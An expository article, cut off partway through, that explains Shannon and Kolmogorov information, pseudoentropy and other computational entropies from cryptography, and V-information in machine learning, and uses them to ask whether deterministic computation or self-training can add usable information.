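# Information measures for observers with limited computing power, and what they imply for self-improving AI

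## Why do the classical theorems say that computation cannot add information?

Information theory measures, in bits, how much an observation reveals about something else. Claude Shannon founded the field in the 1940s on the mathematics of probability. A second branch, algorithmic information theory, grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. It measures the information in a single object, such as a text or an image, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each branch has a theorem to the effect that processing data cannot add information to it, and some people have used these theorems to argue that an AI system cannot improve by training on its own output.

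The theorems are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Three families of measures drop that assumption: pseudoentropy, from cryptography, and V-information and epiplexity, from machine learning. A deterministic computation can increase each of these measures.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) opens with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited time could decrypt them. An analyst with neither the key nor unlimited time cannot use that information.

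Shannon knew that his definition of information leaves out the labour of computation. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he worked through a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a text by the same secret amount. After one intercepted letter, all 26 shifts remain possible. After five letters, in his example, only one shift gives anything that could be English, so no uncertainty about the message remains. The same generally holds for ciphers with short keys. Once enough text has been intercepted, only one key yields a sensible message, so the ciphertext determines the plaintext. Shannon treated the labour of finding that key as a separate quantity, which he called the work characteristic and suggested measuring in man-hours. For a key with as many possible values as there are orderings of the alphabet, he estimated that a machine trying a million keys a second would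 need trillions of years.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable X is the average number of bits needed to encode a draw from it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x)

with logarithms to base 2. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Labels of equal length would cost 3 bits a race. A code that spends one bit on the favourite and six on each of the outsiders costs 2 bits on average, and no unambiguous code does better. In general the best code gives an outcome of probability p about log 1/p bits, and entropy is the average of those lengths.

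Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

*Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) gives an example with two bits, X and Y. At least one of them is 1, and the three possible pairs (10, 01 and 11) are equally likely. X is 1 two times in three, so its entropy is about 0.92 bits. One time in three, Y is 0 and X must be 1. The other two times, Y is 1 and X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing Y therefore leaves an average of 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about X, so Y carries about 0.25 bits of information about X.

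Another of Tulsiani's examples can model perfect encryption. X and Y are independent fair coin flips, and Z is 1 exactly when they differ. Z alone carries no information about X, but Z and Y together determine it. If X is the message, Y the key and Z the ciphertext, even an observer with unlimited time can learn nothing about the message from the ciphertext alone. This kind of cipher requires a key as long as the message. With a shorter key and enough text, the mutual information between ciphertext and message is high, and the message stays secret only because the analyst doesn't have time to work it out.

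The data-processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z comes from Y alone, perhaps with the help of coin flips, and without any further look at X. It states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof uses the chain rule: the information a pair gives about X is the information from one member plus whatever the other adds once the first is known. Bédard expands the information in the pair (Y, Z) both ways:

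I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Z|Y) = 0 and I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The last line contains a zero because someone who has Y learns nothing more about X from anything computed from Y. The term I(X;Y|Z) is the information about X lost in processing. This loss can also be zero. For example, if X is which of two biased coins someone tossed and Y is the full sequence of tosses, the number of heads keeps all the information about X in the sequence.

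Now let X be the opponent's plans, Y the ciphertext and Z the text recovered by breaking the cipher. The inequality still applies, so breaking the cipher adds no information about the plans. Xu and colleagues make the point with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Plaintext and ciphertext determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with anything an analyst might want to predict. Applying a deterministic function f cannot increase entropy either, since H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

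### Kolmogorov complexity

Shannon's quantities are defined for probability distributions, whereas the algorithmic theory assigns a number to each individual string. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts, however long it runs. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a compiler from one language into another has a fixed length (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

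The digits of pi are the standard example of a long string with a short program. The program needs only a fixed routine that can compute any number of digits, plus the number n of digits wanted, which takes on the order of log n bits to write down. A program for a million digits is therefore only a few dozen bits longer than the routine itself, although the digits show no obvious pattern. Most strings have no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

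No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The two theories still agree closely on average, because when data come from a computable distribution, expected Kolmogorov complexity is roughly the entropy.

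The counterpart of the data-processing inequality, in the form that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give it, is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

A program that prints f(x) can be built by joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with a few instructions that feed the output of the first into the second. The shortest program for f(x) can be no longer than this combined program. The constant c covers the connecting instructions and is the same for every x and f. The K(f) term is needed because f can contain information of its own, as a program that stores an encyclopaedia does, but a short f adds almost nothing, whatever it does.

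Algorithmic mutual information obeys a similar law. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Leonid Levin with first observing that processing one string cannot increase its information about another by more than a small amount. Randomising the processing hardly helps, because the probability of gaining d bits is at most about 2^−d, according to *Algorithmic Statistics*.

### The observer's running time is free

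Neither proof takes computing time into account. Shannon's formulas use the true conditional probabilities, which exist whether or not anyone could calculate them. Kolmogorov's definition depends on the length of a program but not on its running time.

The consequences are clearest when we invert a function. Suppose f never sends two inputs to the same output. Then the complexity of f and the complexity of its inverse differ by at most a constant, because a very short program can invert f by trying every input until f gives the required output. The search might run for longer than the universe has existed, but it adds only a few dozen bits, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and not its running time.

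Cryptography starts from the opposite premise, that some computations are infeasible, and makes this precise using polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a·n^b steps on an input of n bits, for some constants a and b. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion for a 1,000-bit input, which a laptop can run in seconds. No machine could try all 2^1000 strings of that length. Cryptographers often also give the attacker an "advice string" of polynomial length for each input size, prepared in advance with unlimited computation, and call such attackers non-uniform. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues for treating the weights of a trained neural network as this kind of advice, since training takes far more computation than any single use of the model.

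An attacker's advantage is how much better than chance it does. The advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible but 1/n^100 is not. This strict definition ensures that an efficient attacker cannot turn a negligible advantage into a useful one by repeating the attack a polynomial number of times.

Two distributions D and E are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell their samples apart. Formally, for every polynomial-time test A that outputs 0 or 1,

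|Pr[A(D) = 1] − Pr[A(E) = 1]| is negligible.

The distributions themselves may be very different. The definition only requires that nobody with limited time can notice.

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every polynomial-time attacker who sees only f(x) for a random x has a negligible probability of finding x or any other input with the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a long-standing candidate, because recovering the primes from the product appears to be hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so every result that relies on them is conditional on their existence.

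Fortnow gives an example in which the classical theory and practice differ widely. Suppose x is drawn at random and f(x) is written down, followed by x. Producing such pairs is easy, but predicting x from f(x) requires inverting f, which can be hard. Yet if f is one-to-one, the entropy of x given f(x) is exactly zero, so in Shannon's theory x adds no information once f(x) is known.

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program G that stretches a short random seed of ℓ bits into a longer string of n bits. Its output is computationally indistinguishable from n fair coin flips, which means that no test running within a given time limit accepts one noticeably more often than the other. The definition needs the time limit because a test with unlimited time could run G on all 2^ℓ seeds and accept a string only if it matched one of the outputs. That test would accept every output of G, but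 at most a 2^ℓ/2^n share of truly random strings.

A pseudorandom generator can be built from any one-way function, and software uses such generators constantly. Jax, a numerical library used in machine learning, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Finzi and colleagues explain why programs can safely use these numbers. Suppose quicksort, a sorting algorithm that makes random choices, ran noticeably slower on a generator's output than on real coin flips. Timing quicksort would then be an efficient test that tells the two apart, but by definition no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from real coin flips.

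The last tool comes from the algorithmic theory and from statistics. A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then encoding the data with the help of that model. For data x and a set of candidate models H, the best total length is

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log 1/P(x|H) ]

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second term is the code length from the horse race, with the model supplying the probabilities. Take a string of a million bits in which exactly 100,000 are 1s in no particular order. The model "all strings of this length with 100,000 ones" takes a few dozen bits beyond a fixed overhead, and picking out the right string from that set takes about 469,000 more.

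Grünwald and Vitányi describe the model part as the structural, meaningful information in the string and the rest as random. The split needs a rule, because a model could contain the whole string and leave nothing for the second part. The usual rule is to take the simplest model among those that minimize the total. With unlimited running time, the model part accounts for all the digits of pi, leaving nothing random.

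### Gains that neither theorem registers

Both theorems imply, oddly, that activities people ordinarily count as learning, such as breaking a cipher or proving a theorem, add almost no information. A short program can list every valid proof from a set of axioms in order of length, so the complete list of proofs up to length n has a complexity barely above that of the axioms plus the few bits needed to write n. By this measure, centuries of number theory added almost nothing to the axioms of arithmetic. Simulation also adds very little, because the state of a simulated system after t steps has at most the complexity of its starting state and its laws, plus about log t bits for the number of steps.

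Finzi and colleagues use the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It started with the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and finished with superhuman play and megabytes of weights. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the randomness, the entire training run is one deterministic program with a short seed. The Kolmogorov complexity of the final weights then cannot exceed the combined length of that program and seed by more than a constant, and the Shannon entropy of the weights cannot exceed that of the seed.

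Finzi and colleagues trace these results to the assumption of unlimited computation. With no limit on running time, a description of the AlphaZero algorithm is as useful as the trained player, since anyone who has the description can produce the player. An observer with only a laptop and an afternoon cannot, so the trained weights are much more useful to that observer than the description.

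## How can a short random seed pass for a long random string?

Cryptographers have measured information for observers with limited time since the early 1980s. They wanted to describe pseudorandom generators, whose output has very little entropy but looks to every efficient test as if it had a great deal. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, defined the measure that is now standard. A random variable X has pseudoentropy at least k if there is a random variable Y such that no efficient test can tell X from Y, and

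H(Y) ≥ k

X itself may have far less entropy than k. Later writers call this measure HILL entropy, after the initials of the four authors.

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. There are 2^256 seeds, so the output has at most 2^256 possible values and at most 256 bits of entropy. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish the output from a million fair coin flips, so it has a million bits of pseudoentropy. A deterministic program can't increase real entropy this way, because H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

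The gain in apparent entropy depends on the observer's time limit. Trying every 256-bit seed would expose the generator, but at a trillion seeds a second this would take more than 10^57 years. An observer who could finish the search would find at most 256 bits of entropy in the string.

### From a one-way function to a generator

Håstad and colleagues proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Getting a one-way function from a generator is easy, because anyone who could recover seeds from outputs could also tell outputs from random strings. Getting a generator from an arbitrary one-way function is much harder, and pseudoentropy was one of the tools they introduced to do it.

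The simplest case is a one-way permutation, a one-way function f that rearranges the n-bit strings among themselves, so that every string is the output of exactly one input. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a generator for this case:

g(x, r) = (f(x), r, x·r)

Here x and r are random n-bit strings, and x·r is a single bit. It is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. For example, if x = 1011 and r = 0110, then r has 1s in the second and third positions. The bits of x in those positions are 0 and 1, so x·r is 1.

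The input has 2n bits and the output has 2n + 1. The last bit adds no real entropy, since f(x) determines x, and x and r determine x·r. But no efficient algorithm can predict that bit noticeably better than chance. Anyone who could would be able to invert f, by using the guesses to make a short list of candidates for x and applying f to each to find the right one. The output therefore has 2n bits of entropy and 2n + 1 bits of pseudoentropy.

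A generator that adds only one bit to its seed can still produce a long string, because we can run it repeatedly. After each run, we set one bit of the output aside and use the rest as the next seed. A generator that turns 256 bits into 257 produces a million bits after 999,744 rounds, counting the 256 bits left over from the last round.

Two things can go wrong when f is not a permutation. Its outputs may be visibly non-random; for instance, they might all start with 0. It may also send many inputs to the same output. If every output has 2^(n/4) inputs, applying f loses n/4 bits of entropy, which a gain of one bit doesn't make up for. In that case x·r is also almost random to an observer with unlimited time, so there is hardly any gap between real and apparent entropy.

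*Computational Entropy* (Vadhan, 2019) describes the general construction in three steps. The first builds a source whose pseudoentropy exceeds its real entropy, if only slightly. Håstad and colleagues do this by appending a hash of x, a scrambled summary computed by a randomly chosen function. If every output of f has 2^(n/4) inputs, a hash slightly longer than n/4 bits almost determines x without making it feasible to find, and the bit x·r becomes useful again. For a general f, the number of inputs varies across outputs and may be infeasible to compute, so the construction picks the hash length at random. The length is right only about one time in n, which is one reason the gap between pseudoentropy and real entropy is small.

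The second step takes many independent copies of the source, which makes the gap larger and more reliable. Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when the most likely outcome is easy to guess. Cryptographers often prefer min-entropy, which is log 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely outcome. A source that outputs all zeros half the time, and a random 1,000-bit string otherwise, has about 500 bits of entropy but just 1 bit of min-entropy. With t copies, both the entropy and the gap grow in proportion to t. If we ignore some very unlikely outcomes, the min-entropy of the copies falls short of their entropy by an amount that grows only like √t, so with enough copies the shortfall is small compared with the gap.

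The third step hashes the copies down to a length slightly below their apparent min-entropy. Hashing Y, which really has that much min-entropy, produces nearly uniform bits, by a theorem of ordinary information theory. Hashing is fast, so an efficient test that could tell hashed X from hashed Y would give an efficient way to tell X from Y, and there is none. Hashed X therefore also passes for uniform. The output can be longer than the seed because producing X takes less randomness than X appears to contain.

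The original construction needs a seed far too long to be practical. Vadhan puts its length at about n^10 bits for a one-way function on n bits. For n = 256, leaving out constants, that is 2^80 bits, or about 10^24. Later constructions reduced this to about n³, or 17 million bits. Holenstein and Sinha proved in *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls* that any construction that treats the one-way function as a black box must call it at least about n/log n times. Working software uses generators built directly from ciphers instead.

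### Other definitions of computational entropy

With unlimited computation, entropy has several equivalent descriptions, including how far one can compress a source and how hard its output is to guess. These descriptions are no longer equivalent when computation is limited, so there are several different definitions of entropy in that setting.

Andrew Yao proposed a definition of computational entropy based on compression in 1982, before HILL entropy existed. *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility* (Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin, 2007) uses a later version by Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson (2003). In that version, X has Yao entropy at least k if, for every length ℓ, any efficient method of compressing X to ℓ bits and decompressing it recovers X with probability at most about 2^(ℓ−k). For example, if X is compressed to k − 10 bits, it can be recovered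 at most about one time in a thousand.

A source X with high HILL entropy also has high Yao entropy. High HILL entropy means that no efficient test can tell X from some source Y that has high entropy. If an efficient compressor worked noticeably better on X than on Y, then compressing a string, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original would be such a test.

Metric entropy changes the order of two requirements in the HILL definition. Skórski (2013), in *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy*, sets them side by side:

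HILL: there is a Y with entropy at least k that fools every test.

Metric: for every test there is a Y with entropy at least k that fools it.

Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson proved that metric entropy guarantees the same amount of HILL entropy against smaller tests, even though metric entropy allows each test its own Y. Their proof treats the definition as a game in which one player picks Y and the other picks a test. The min-max theorem lets the players swap turns, provided the player picking tests can average several together. For strings of n bits, averaging on the order of n/δ² tests is enough, where δ is the extra error allowed. The resulting loss in test size is polynomial but can be large. For a million-bit string and an extra error of 1%, the average runs over about ten billion tests.

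Hsiao and colleagues introduced unpredictability entropy for observers who have some related information Z. Roughly, X has unpredictability entropy at least k given Z if no efficient circuit can guess X from Z with probability above 2^−k. For example, an input x to a one-way permutation f has zero real entropy given f(x), because f(x) determines x. Its HILL entropy is also close to zero, since an efficient test can check whether a proposed x matches f(x). But if no efficient circuit can find x with probability above 2^−100, its unpredictability entropy is at least 100 bits. The analyst with an intercepted ciphertext is often in this position, able to recognise the one plaintext that fits but unable to find it.

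HILL entropy is the most demanding of these three conditional measures and Yao entropy the least. Hsiao and colleagues proved that k bits of HILL entropy imply k bits of unpredictability entropy, which in turn imply k bits of Yao entropy. Vadhan reports that HILL and unpredictability entropy differ by a negligible amount when the length of X is only of order log n.

For longer strings, Yao entropy can be much larger than HILL entropy. Hsiao and colleagues showed this with a source X that consists of a generator's output from an n-bit seed and a proof that the output came from the generator. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means someone can check it without learning anything about the seed. The proof system needs a public random string, Z.

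Checking the proof is an efficient test that X always passes. There are 2^n seeds and at most 2^(2n) acceptable proofs for each, so apart from a negligible share of cases, at most 2^(3n) strings can pass. A source with 3n + 1 bits of min-entropy would fail about half the time or more, so X has less HILL entropy than that. But the proof reveals nothing about the seed, so it doesn't help compress the generator's output, and the Yao entropy of X is at least the length of that output. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, X has less than 769 bits of HILL entropy and at least a million bits of Yao entropy.

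This result assumes that it is hard to recognise squares modulo the product of two large secret primes, a standard assumption in cryptography. Hsiao and colleagues left open whether Yao entropy can exceed HILL entropy when the observer has no Z.

### What happens when some bits leak

If an observer learns m bits of information about X, its min-entropy falls by at most m on average. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (Skórski, 2013) gives the computational counterpart, the leakage lemma, for metric entropy. The entropy again falls by at most m bits, but the bound on the error (how well a test can do) grows by a factor of 2^m. If the million-bit output passes for random with an error of at most 2^−100 and 30 bits of information about it leak, at least 999,970 bits of computational entropy remain, with an error of at most 2^−70.

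The growing error keeps the lemma from giving a false result when the entire 256-bit seed leaks. No uncertainty then remains about the output, but subtracting only the leaked bits would leave 999,744 bits. Even before the leak, a test that stores one of the generator's outputs and accepts only that string has an advantage of about 2^−256. Multiplying this by 2^256 gives an error of about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

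The leakage chain rule extends the lemma to successive leaks. For ordinary min-entropy, a second leak of m bits lowers the entropy by at most m more bits, whatever leaked before. This rule doesn't always hold for computational entropy. Skórski cites a counterexample by Krenn and colleagues in which leaking a single further bit causes a dramatic drop. Skórski proposes a slightly stricter definition for which the chain rule does hold.

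Physicists have recently developed quantum versions of these measures. Avidan, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies*, proved a data-processing inequality that accounts for the computation used. Processing the side information with a circuit of t gates helps an observer limited to s gates no more than allowing that observer t extra gates would. Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Computational relative entropy*, derived an entropy that gives the best compression rate for quantum states when all operations must be efficient.

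### Sources that behave as if they had less entropy

HILL entropy is useful only as a lower bound. If a source had "pseudoentropy at most k" whenever it was indistinguishable from something with entropy at most k, every source would have very low pseudoentropy, as Vadhan notes. For example, efficient tests cannot distinguish a million coin flips from a random choice from a suitable fixed list of million-bit strings. The list has to be longer than any polynomial, but the entropy of a choice from it is only the logarithm of its length.

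*Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, to capture sources that behave as if they had less entropy than they do. Its first example uses a collision-resistant hash function h, which shortens its input but makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. A program picks a random 1,000-bit string x, publishes the 256-bit value h(x), and then publishes x. Many inputs share each hash value, so x still has at least 744 bits of entropy once h(x) is public.

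Now suppose a cheating program tries to produce the same kind of output while keeping its choice of x open for as long as possible. After publishing a hash value, it can find at most one x that fits, because finding two would give a collision. So given everything the program has done so far, x has essentially no entropy left. Accessible entropy is the highest total that any efficient program of this kind can achieve, where the total is the sum of the entropy of each output block given all the program's earlier coin flips. Inaccessible entropy is the real entropy minus the accessible entropy.

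Haitner and colleagues proved that any one-way function f gives a source with inaccessible entropy. The source outputs f(x) one bit at a time, then x. It has n bits of real entropy but at most n − log n bits of accessible entropy. The simplest case is when f is a permutation. If an efficient program could access all n bits, each bit of f(x) it output would have to be a fair coin flip, whatever came before. We could then invert f on a target string by rerunning each step until its bit matched the target, which would take two tries on average. After n steps, the program would have to output an x that f maps to the target, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

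This kind of entropy gap is useful for commitment schemes, which are cryptographic protocols that work like locking a message in a safe. Even a receiver with unlimited time cannot tell which message is inside, so the message's real entropy stays high. But the sender cannot feasibly open the safe to reveal a different message, so the message's accessible entropy is close to zero.

### What a model can learn from pseudorandom data

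A machine-learning model trained on a generator's output is also an observer with limited time. Fortnow proved in 2026 that such a model can do no better than treat the output as random.

The theorem compares distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(D‖μ), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from D with a code designed for μ instead of D. Training a language model to predict text minimizes this quantity, where D is the source of the text and μ is the model. Now let D be the output distribution of a pseudorandom generator and U the uniform distribution on strings of the same length. If different seeds give different outputs, KL(D‖U) is 999,744 bits for the million-bit generator, because a code designed for U needs a million bits per string and a code designed for D needs only 256.

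Fortnow considers models μ that are P/poly-computable, which means that their probabilities can be calculated in polynomial time with the help of an advice string. He also requires polynomially bounded max-entropy, so that no string of length n has a probability below 2^(−n^k), for some constant k. The theorem then states:

if KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U), then KL(U‖μ) is negligible

In other words, a model that fits the pseudorandom data at least as well as the uniform distribution does must itself be almost uniform.

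The proof looks at how many more bits the model's code uses for a string x than writing x out in full would:

excess(x) = log 1/μ(x) − n

1. On strings from the generator, the average excess is KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U). By assumption, this is zero or less.
2. On uniformly random strings, the average excess is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative.
3. The two averages can differ only negligibly. The excess is efficient to compute and its size is polynomially bounded, so we could turn any larger difference into an efficient test that tells the generator's output from random strings.

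KL(U‖μ) is therefore at most negligible. The same steps show that no such model can beat the uniform distribution by more than a negligible amount. An observer with unlimited time could save 999,744 bits on every string, while an efficient model saves essentially nothing. The advice string can come from any amount of training, so more training doesn't change the result as long as the finished model has to run in polynomial time.

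Fortnow argues that neural networks fit these conditions well. A language model calculates the probability of each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole string. Its final layer uses a formula called softmax, which never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Even without the bound on max-entropy, the model must still be statistically close to uniform, although KL(U‖μ) may be large because of a few strings that the model gives almost no probability.

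The generator increases apparent randomness, from which a learner can learn nothing. The output has a very short description in terms of the seed, but an observer with limited computing power can't feasibly find it. So an increase in pseudoentropy is not evidence that a system could learn more from its own output.

The theorem assumes a fresh random seed for every string. If a secret key is reused, there can be something to learn. Fortnow gives an example using a cipher such as AES, where each data point is an encrypted random message followed by the original message, and the key is always the same. A model with the key stored in its weights could decrypt the first part and predict the second perfectly. This model would run quickly, but no efficient training process can find it from the data, because finding it would break the cipher.

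## How much can a limited predictor use, and why can preprocessing raise it?

Pseudoentropy measures how random a source looks to efficient tests. Machine-learning researchers usually ask a narrower question, which is how well a certain kind of model can predict one thing, such as a message's topic, from another, such as its text. Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, also called usable information, to measure this. It works like mutual information, except that every prediction must come from a chosen set of models, V.

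### Predictive families

A model f in V takes an input x and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. We write f[x](y) for the probability it gives to y. A model can also receive an empty input, ∅, and then has to predict Y without any evidence. As in the horse race, an outcome with predicted probability p costs log 1/p bits. V-entropy is the lowest average cost that models in V can achieve, or approach as closely as we like:

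H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[ log 1/f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ log 1/f[X](Y) ]

V-information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that cost:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues call a set of models V a predictive family only if it satisfies a condition they named optional ignorance, which means that an observer who sees X can ignore it. Formally, if any model in V outputs a distribution P for some input, V must also contain a model that outputs P for every input, including the empty one.

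Without this condition, the measure can give absurd results. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips, and every model that receives X must assign probability 0.9 to Y matching it. Predicting 50/50 without X gives an average loss of 1 bit, but predicting with X gives about 1.74 bits, so X would carry −0.74 bits of information about Y. The measure can also be positive when X and Y are independent. Suppose Y comes up heads 90% of the time, and the models can predict those odds only when they receive an input, and otherwise must predict 50/50. Any unrelated X would then seem to carry 0.53 bits about Y. Xu and colleagues proved that under optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, and is zero whenever X and Y are independent. Most neural networks satisfy the condition, because setting the weights on the input to zero makes a network ignore it.

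If V contains every possible model, V-information equals mutual information. For a given x, a model's average log loss is H(Y|x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. The best model outputs the true probabilities, so the divergence is zero and the remaining loss is Shannon's conditional entropy.

A much smaller family gives back a familiar statistic. Let each model predict a bell curve for Y, with a fixed variance of 1/2 and a centre that is a linear function of x. With natural logarithms, the cost of a prediction is then its squared error plus a constant. V-information is the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear fit, so

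I_V(X→Y) = R² · Var(Y)

where R² is the share of the variance that linear regression explains. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses R² in this way to measure how much a text adds to a forecast based on past values of a time series. The result depends on how the researcher turns the text into numbers, because a linear model can use some encodings and not others.

A smaller V can't lower either entropy, but it can raise or lower the difference between them, which can even exceed the mutual information. Suppose Y is heads 90% of the time, X reveals Y, and the models in V can only assign 50/50 odds or give one outcome probability 1. X then reduces the expected loss from one bit to zero, although Y has only 0.47 bits of entropy. This can't happen if V contains a model that assigns Y's outcomes their true frequencies, which ordinary classifiers can learn. V-information is then at most the mutual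 information, and the shortfall is H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X). *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls this difference the V-entropy gap. It is the part of H_V(Y|X) that comes from the limits of the models rather than from the data.

### One bit that logistic regression cannot use

Let X be a pair of independent fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 exactly when they differ. Each flip alone carries no information about Y, but the pair carries 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses this as its standard example of information that exists only in a combination of variables.

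Let V be logistic regression, which computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts that Y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−s). When both weights are zero, the prediction does not depend on the input, so V is a predictive family. Without X, the best prediction is 50/50, which gives a log loss of 1 bit.

Seeing X doesn't help. Let c(s) = log(1 + e^s), which is the cost of a score s when the answer is 0. When the answer is 1, the cost is c(−s). The four inputs are equally likely, so the average cost is

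¼ [ c(s₀₀) + c(s₁₁) + c(−s₀₁) + c(−s₁₀) ]

The score is linear, so s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₀₁ + s₁₀, and the four numbers inside the brackets add up to zero. The function c curves upward, so its average over several points is at least its value at their average. The four numbers average to 0, so the average of c over them is at least c(0) = log 2, or 1 bit. Therefore no choice of weights predicts Y better than a coin flip, and the V-information from X to Y is exactly 0.

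Now a preprocessor computes Z = X₁ XOR X₂ and passes Z to the logistic regression. With a weight of 20 and b = −10, the average loss is below 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like. V-information has risen from 0 bits to 1. The mutual information with Y is 1 bit both before and after, because Z and Y are the same bit.

Finzi and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues never explicitly prove that V-information can violate the data-processing inequality. The XOR calculation proves that it can, without relying on any unproved assumption about cryptography.

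Zero V-information is a stronger result than the well-known one that no straight line separates XOR's two classes, which *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A line can still classify three of the four inputs correctly. Logistic regression gains nothing from those three, because any weights that favor the correct class on all of them favor the wrong class even more strongly on the fourth.

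The effect also appears in estimates from data. *Entropy from Machine Learning* (2019) generated 100 random bits and appended 50 more, each the XOR of two earlier ones, so the true entropy was 100 bits. An estimate based on logistic regression was far too high. One based on boosted decision trees, which can represent XOR, was more accurate, but it needed at least 400 trees instead of the default 100.

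Preprocessing can raise V-information only if it does something that the models in V cannot do themselves. Suppose V is closed under the preprocessing t, meaning that for every model f in V, the model that first applies t and then f is also in V. Then some model in V can already do with X whatever f does with t(X), so applying t first can't raise V-information. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) proves a general version of this for restricted decision rules. Logistic regression isn't closed under XOR, so computing the XOR first can help it. A neural network with a hidden layer can compute XOR internally, so it gets the full bit from the raw pair.

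Deep learning constantly uses gains like this. The last layer of a typical image classifier is a logistic regression, and the earlier layers are its preprocessor. They cannot add to the mutual information between the pixels and the label, but they can turn the pixels into features that a linear model can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction when it compares networks' internal representations: a representation that encodes Y in a very nonlinear way can have high mutual information with Y but contain little information that a linear predictor can use.

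### Ciphers and one-way functions

In Xu and colleagues' RSA example, V is a class of language-processing models that predict the topic of a message. The ciphertext gives these models almost no V-information about the topic. Decrypting it first gives them as much as the plaintext would, although the mutual information stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a violation of the data-processing inequality or only a gain in access, but they don't dispute the size of the gain.

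*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a version with much stronger predictors. The task is to find X·r, the bit in Goldreich and Levin's generator that records whether X has an odd or even number of 1s at randomly chosen positions. A program given X can always answer correctly in time proportional to n, but no polynomial-time program given f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, does noticeably better than chance. If V contains all polynomial-time predictors, X therefore provides 1 bit of V-information about the answer, and f(X) provides a negligible amount.

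Unlike mutual information, V-information can differ between the two directions. If h is a one-way function and V contains all polynomial-time predictors, X carries far more V-information about h(X) than h(X) carries about X. A possible example is rule 30, a cellular automaton made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Running it forwards is easy, and researchers believe that running it backwards is hard. Finzi and colleagues used rule 30 to look for the asymmetry in trained networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the row after eight steps from the starting row, and to predict the starting row from the later one. The models' prediction loss reached the Shannon entropy in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse as the row grew longer.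 This fits the theory, although the gap could also come from a failure of training.

### Estimating V-information from data

In practice we have N examples and not the true distribution. The empirical V-information, Î_V, is the same difference of best average costs, calculated on those examples. Xu and colleagues proved a bound of the kind called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

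|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·R_N + 2B·√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

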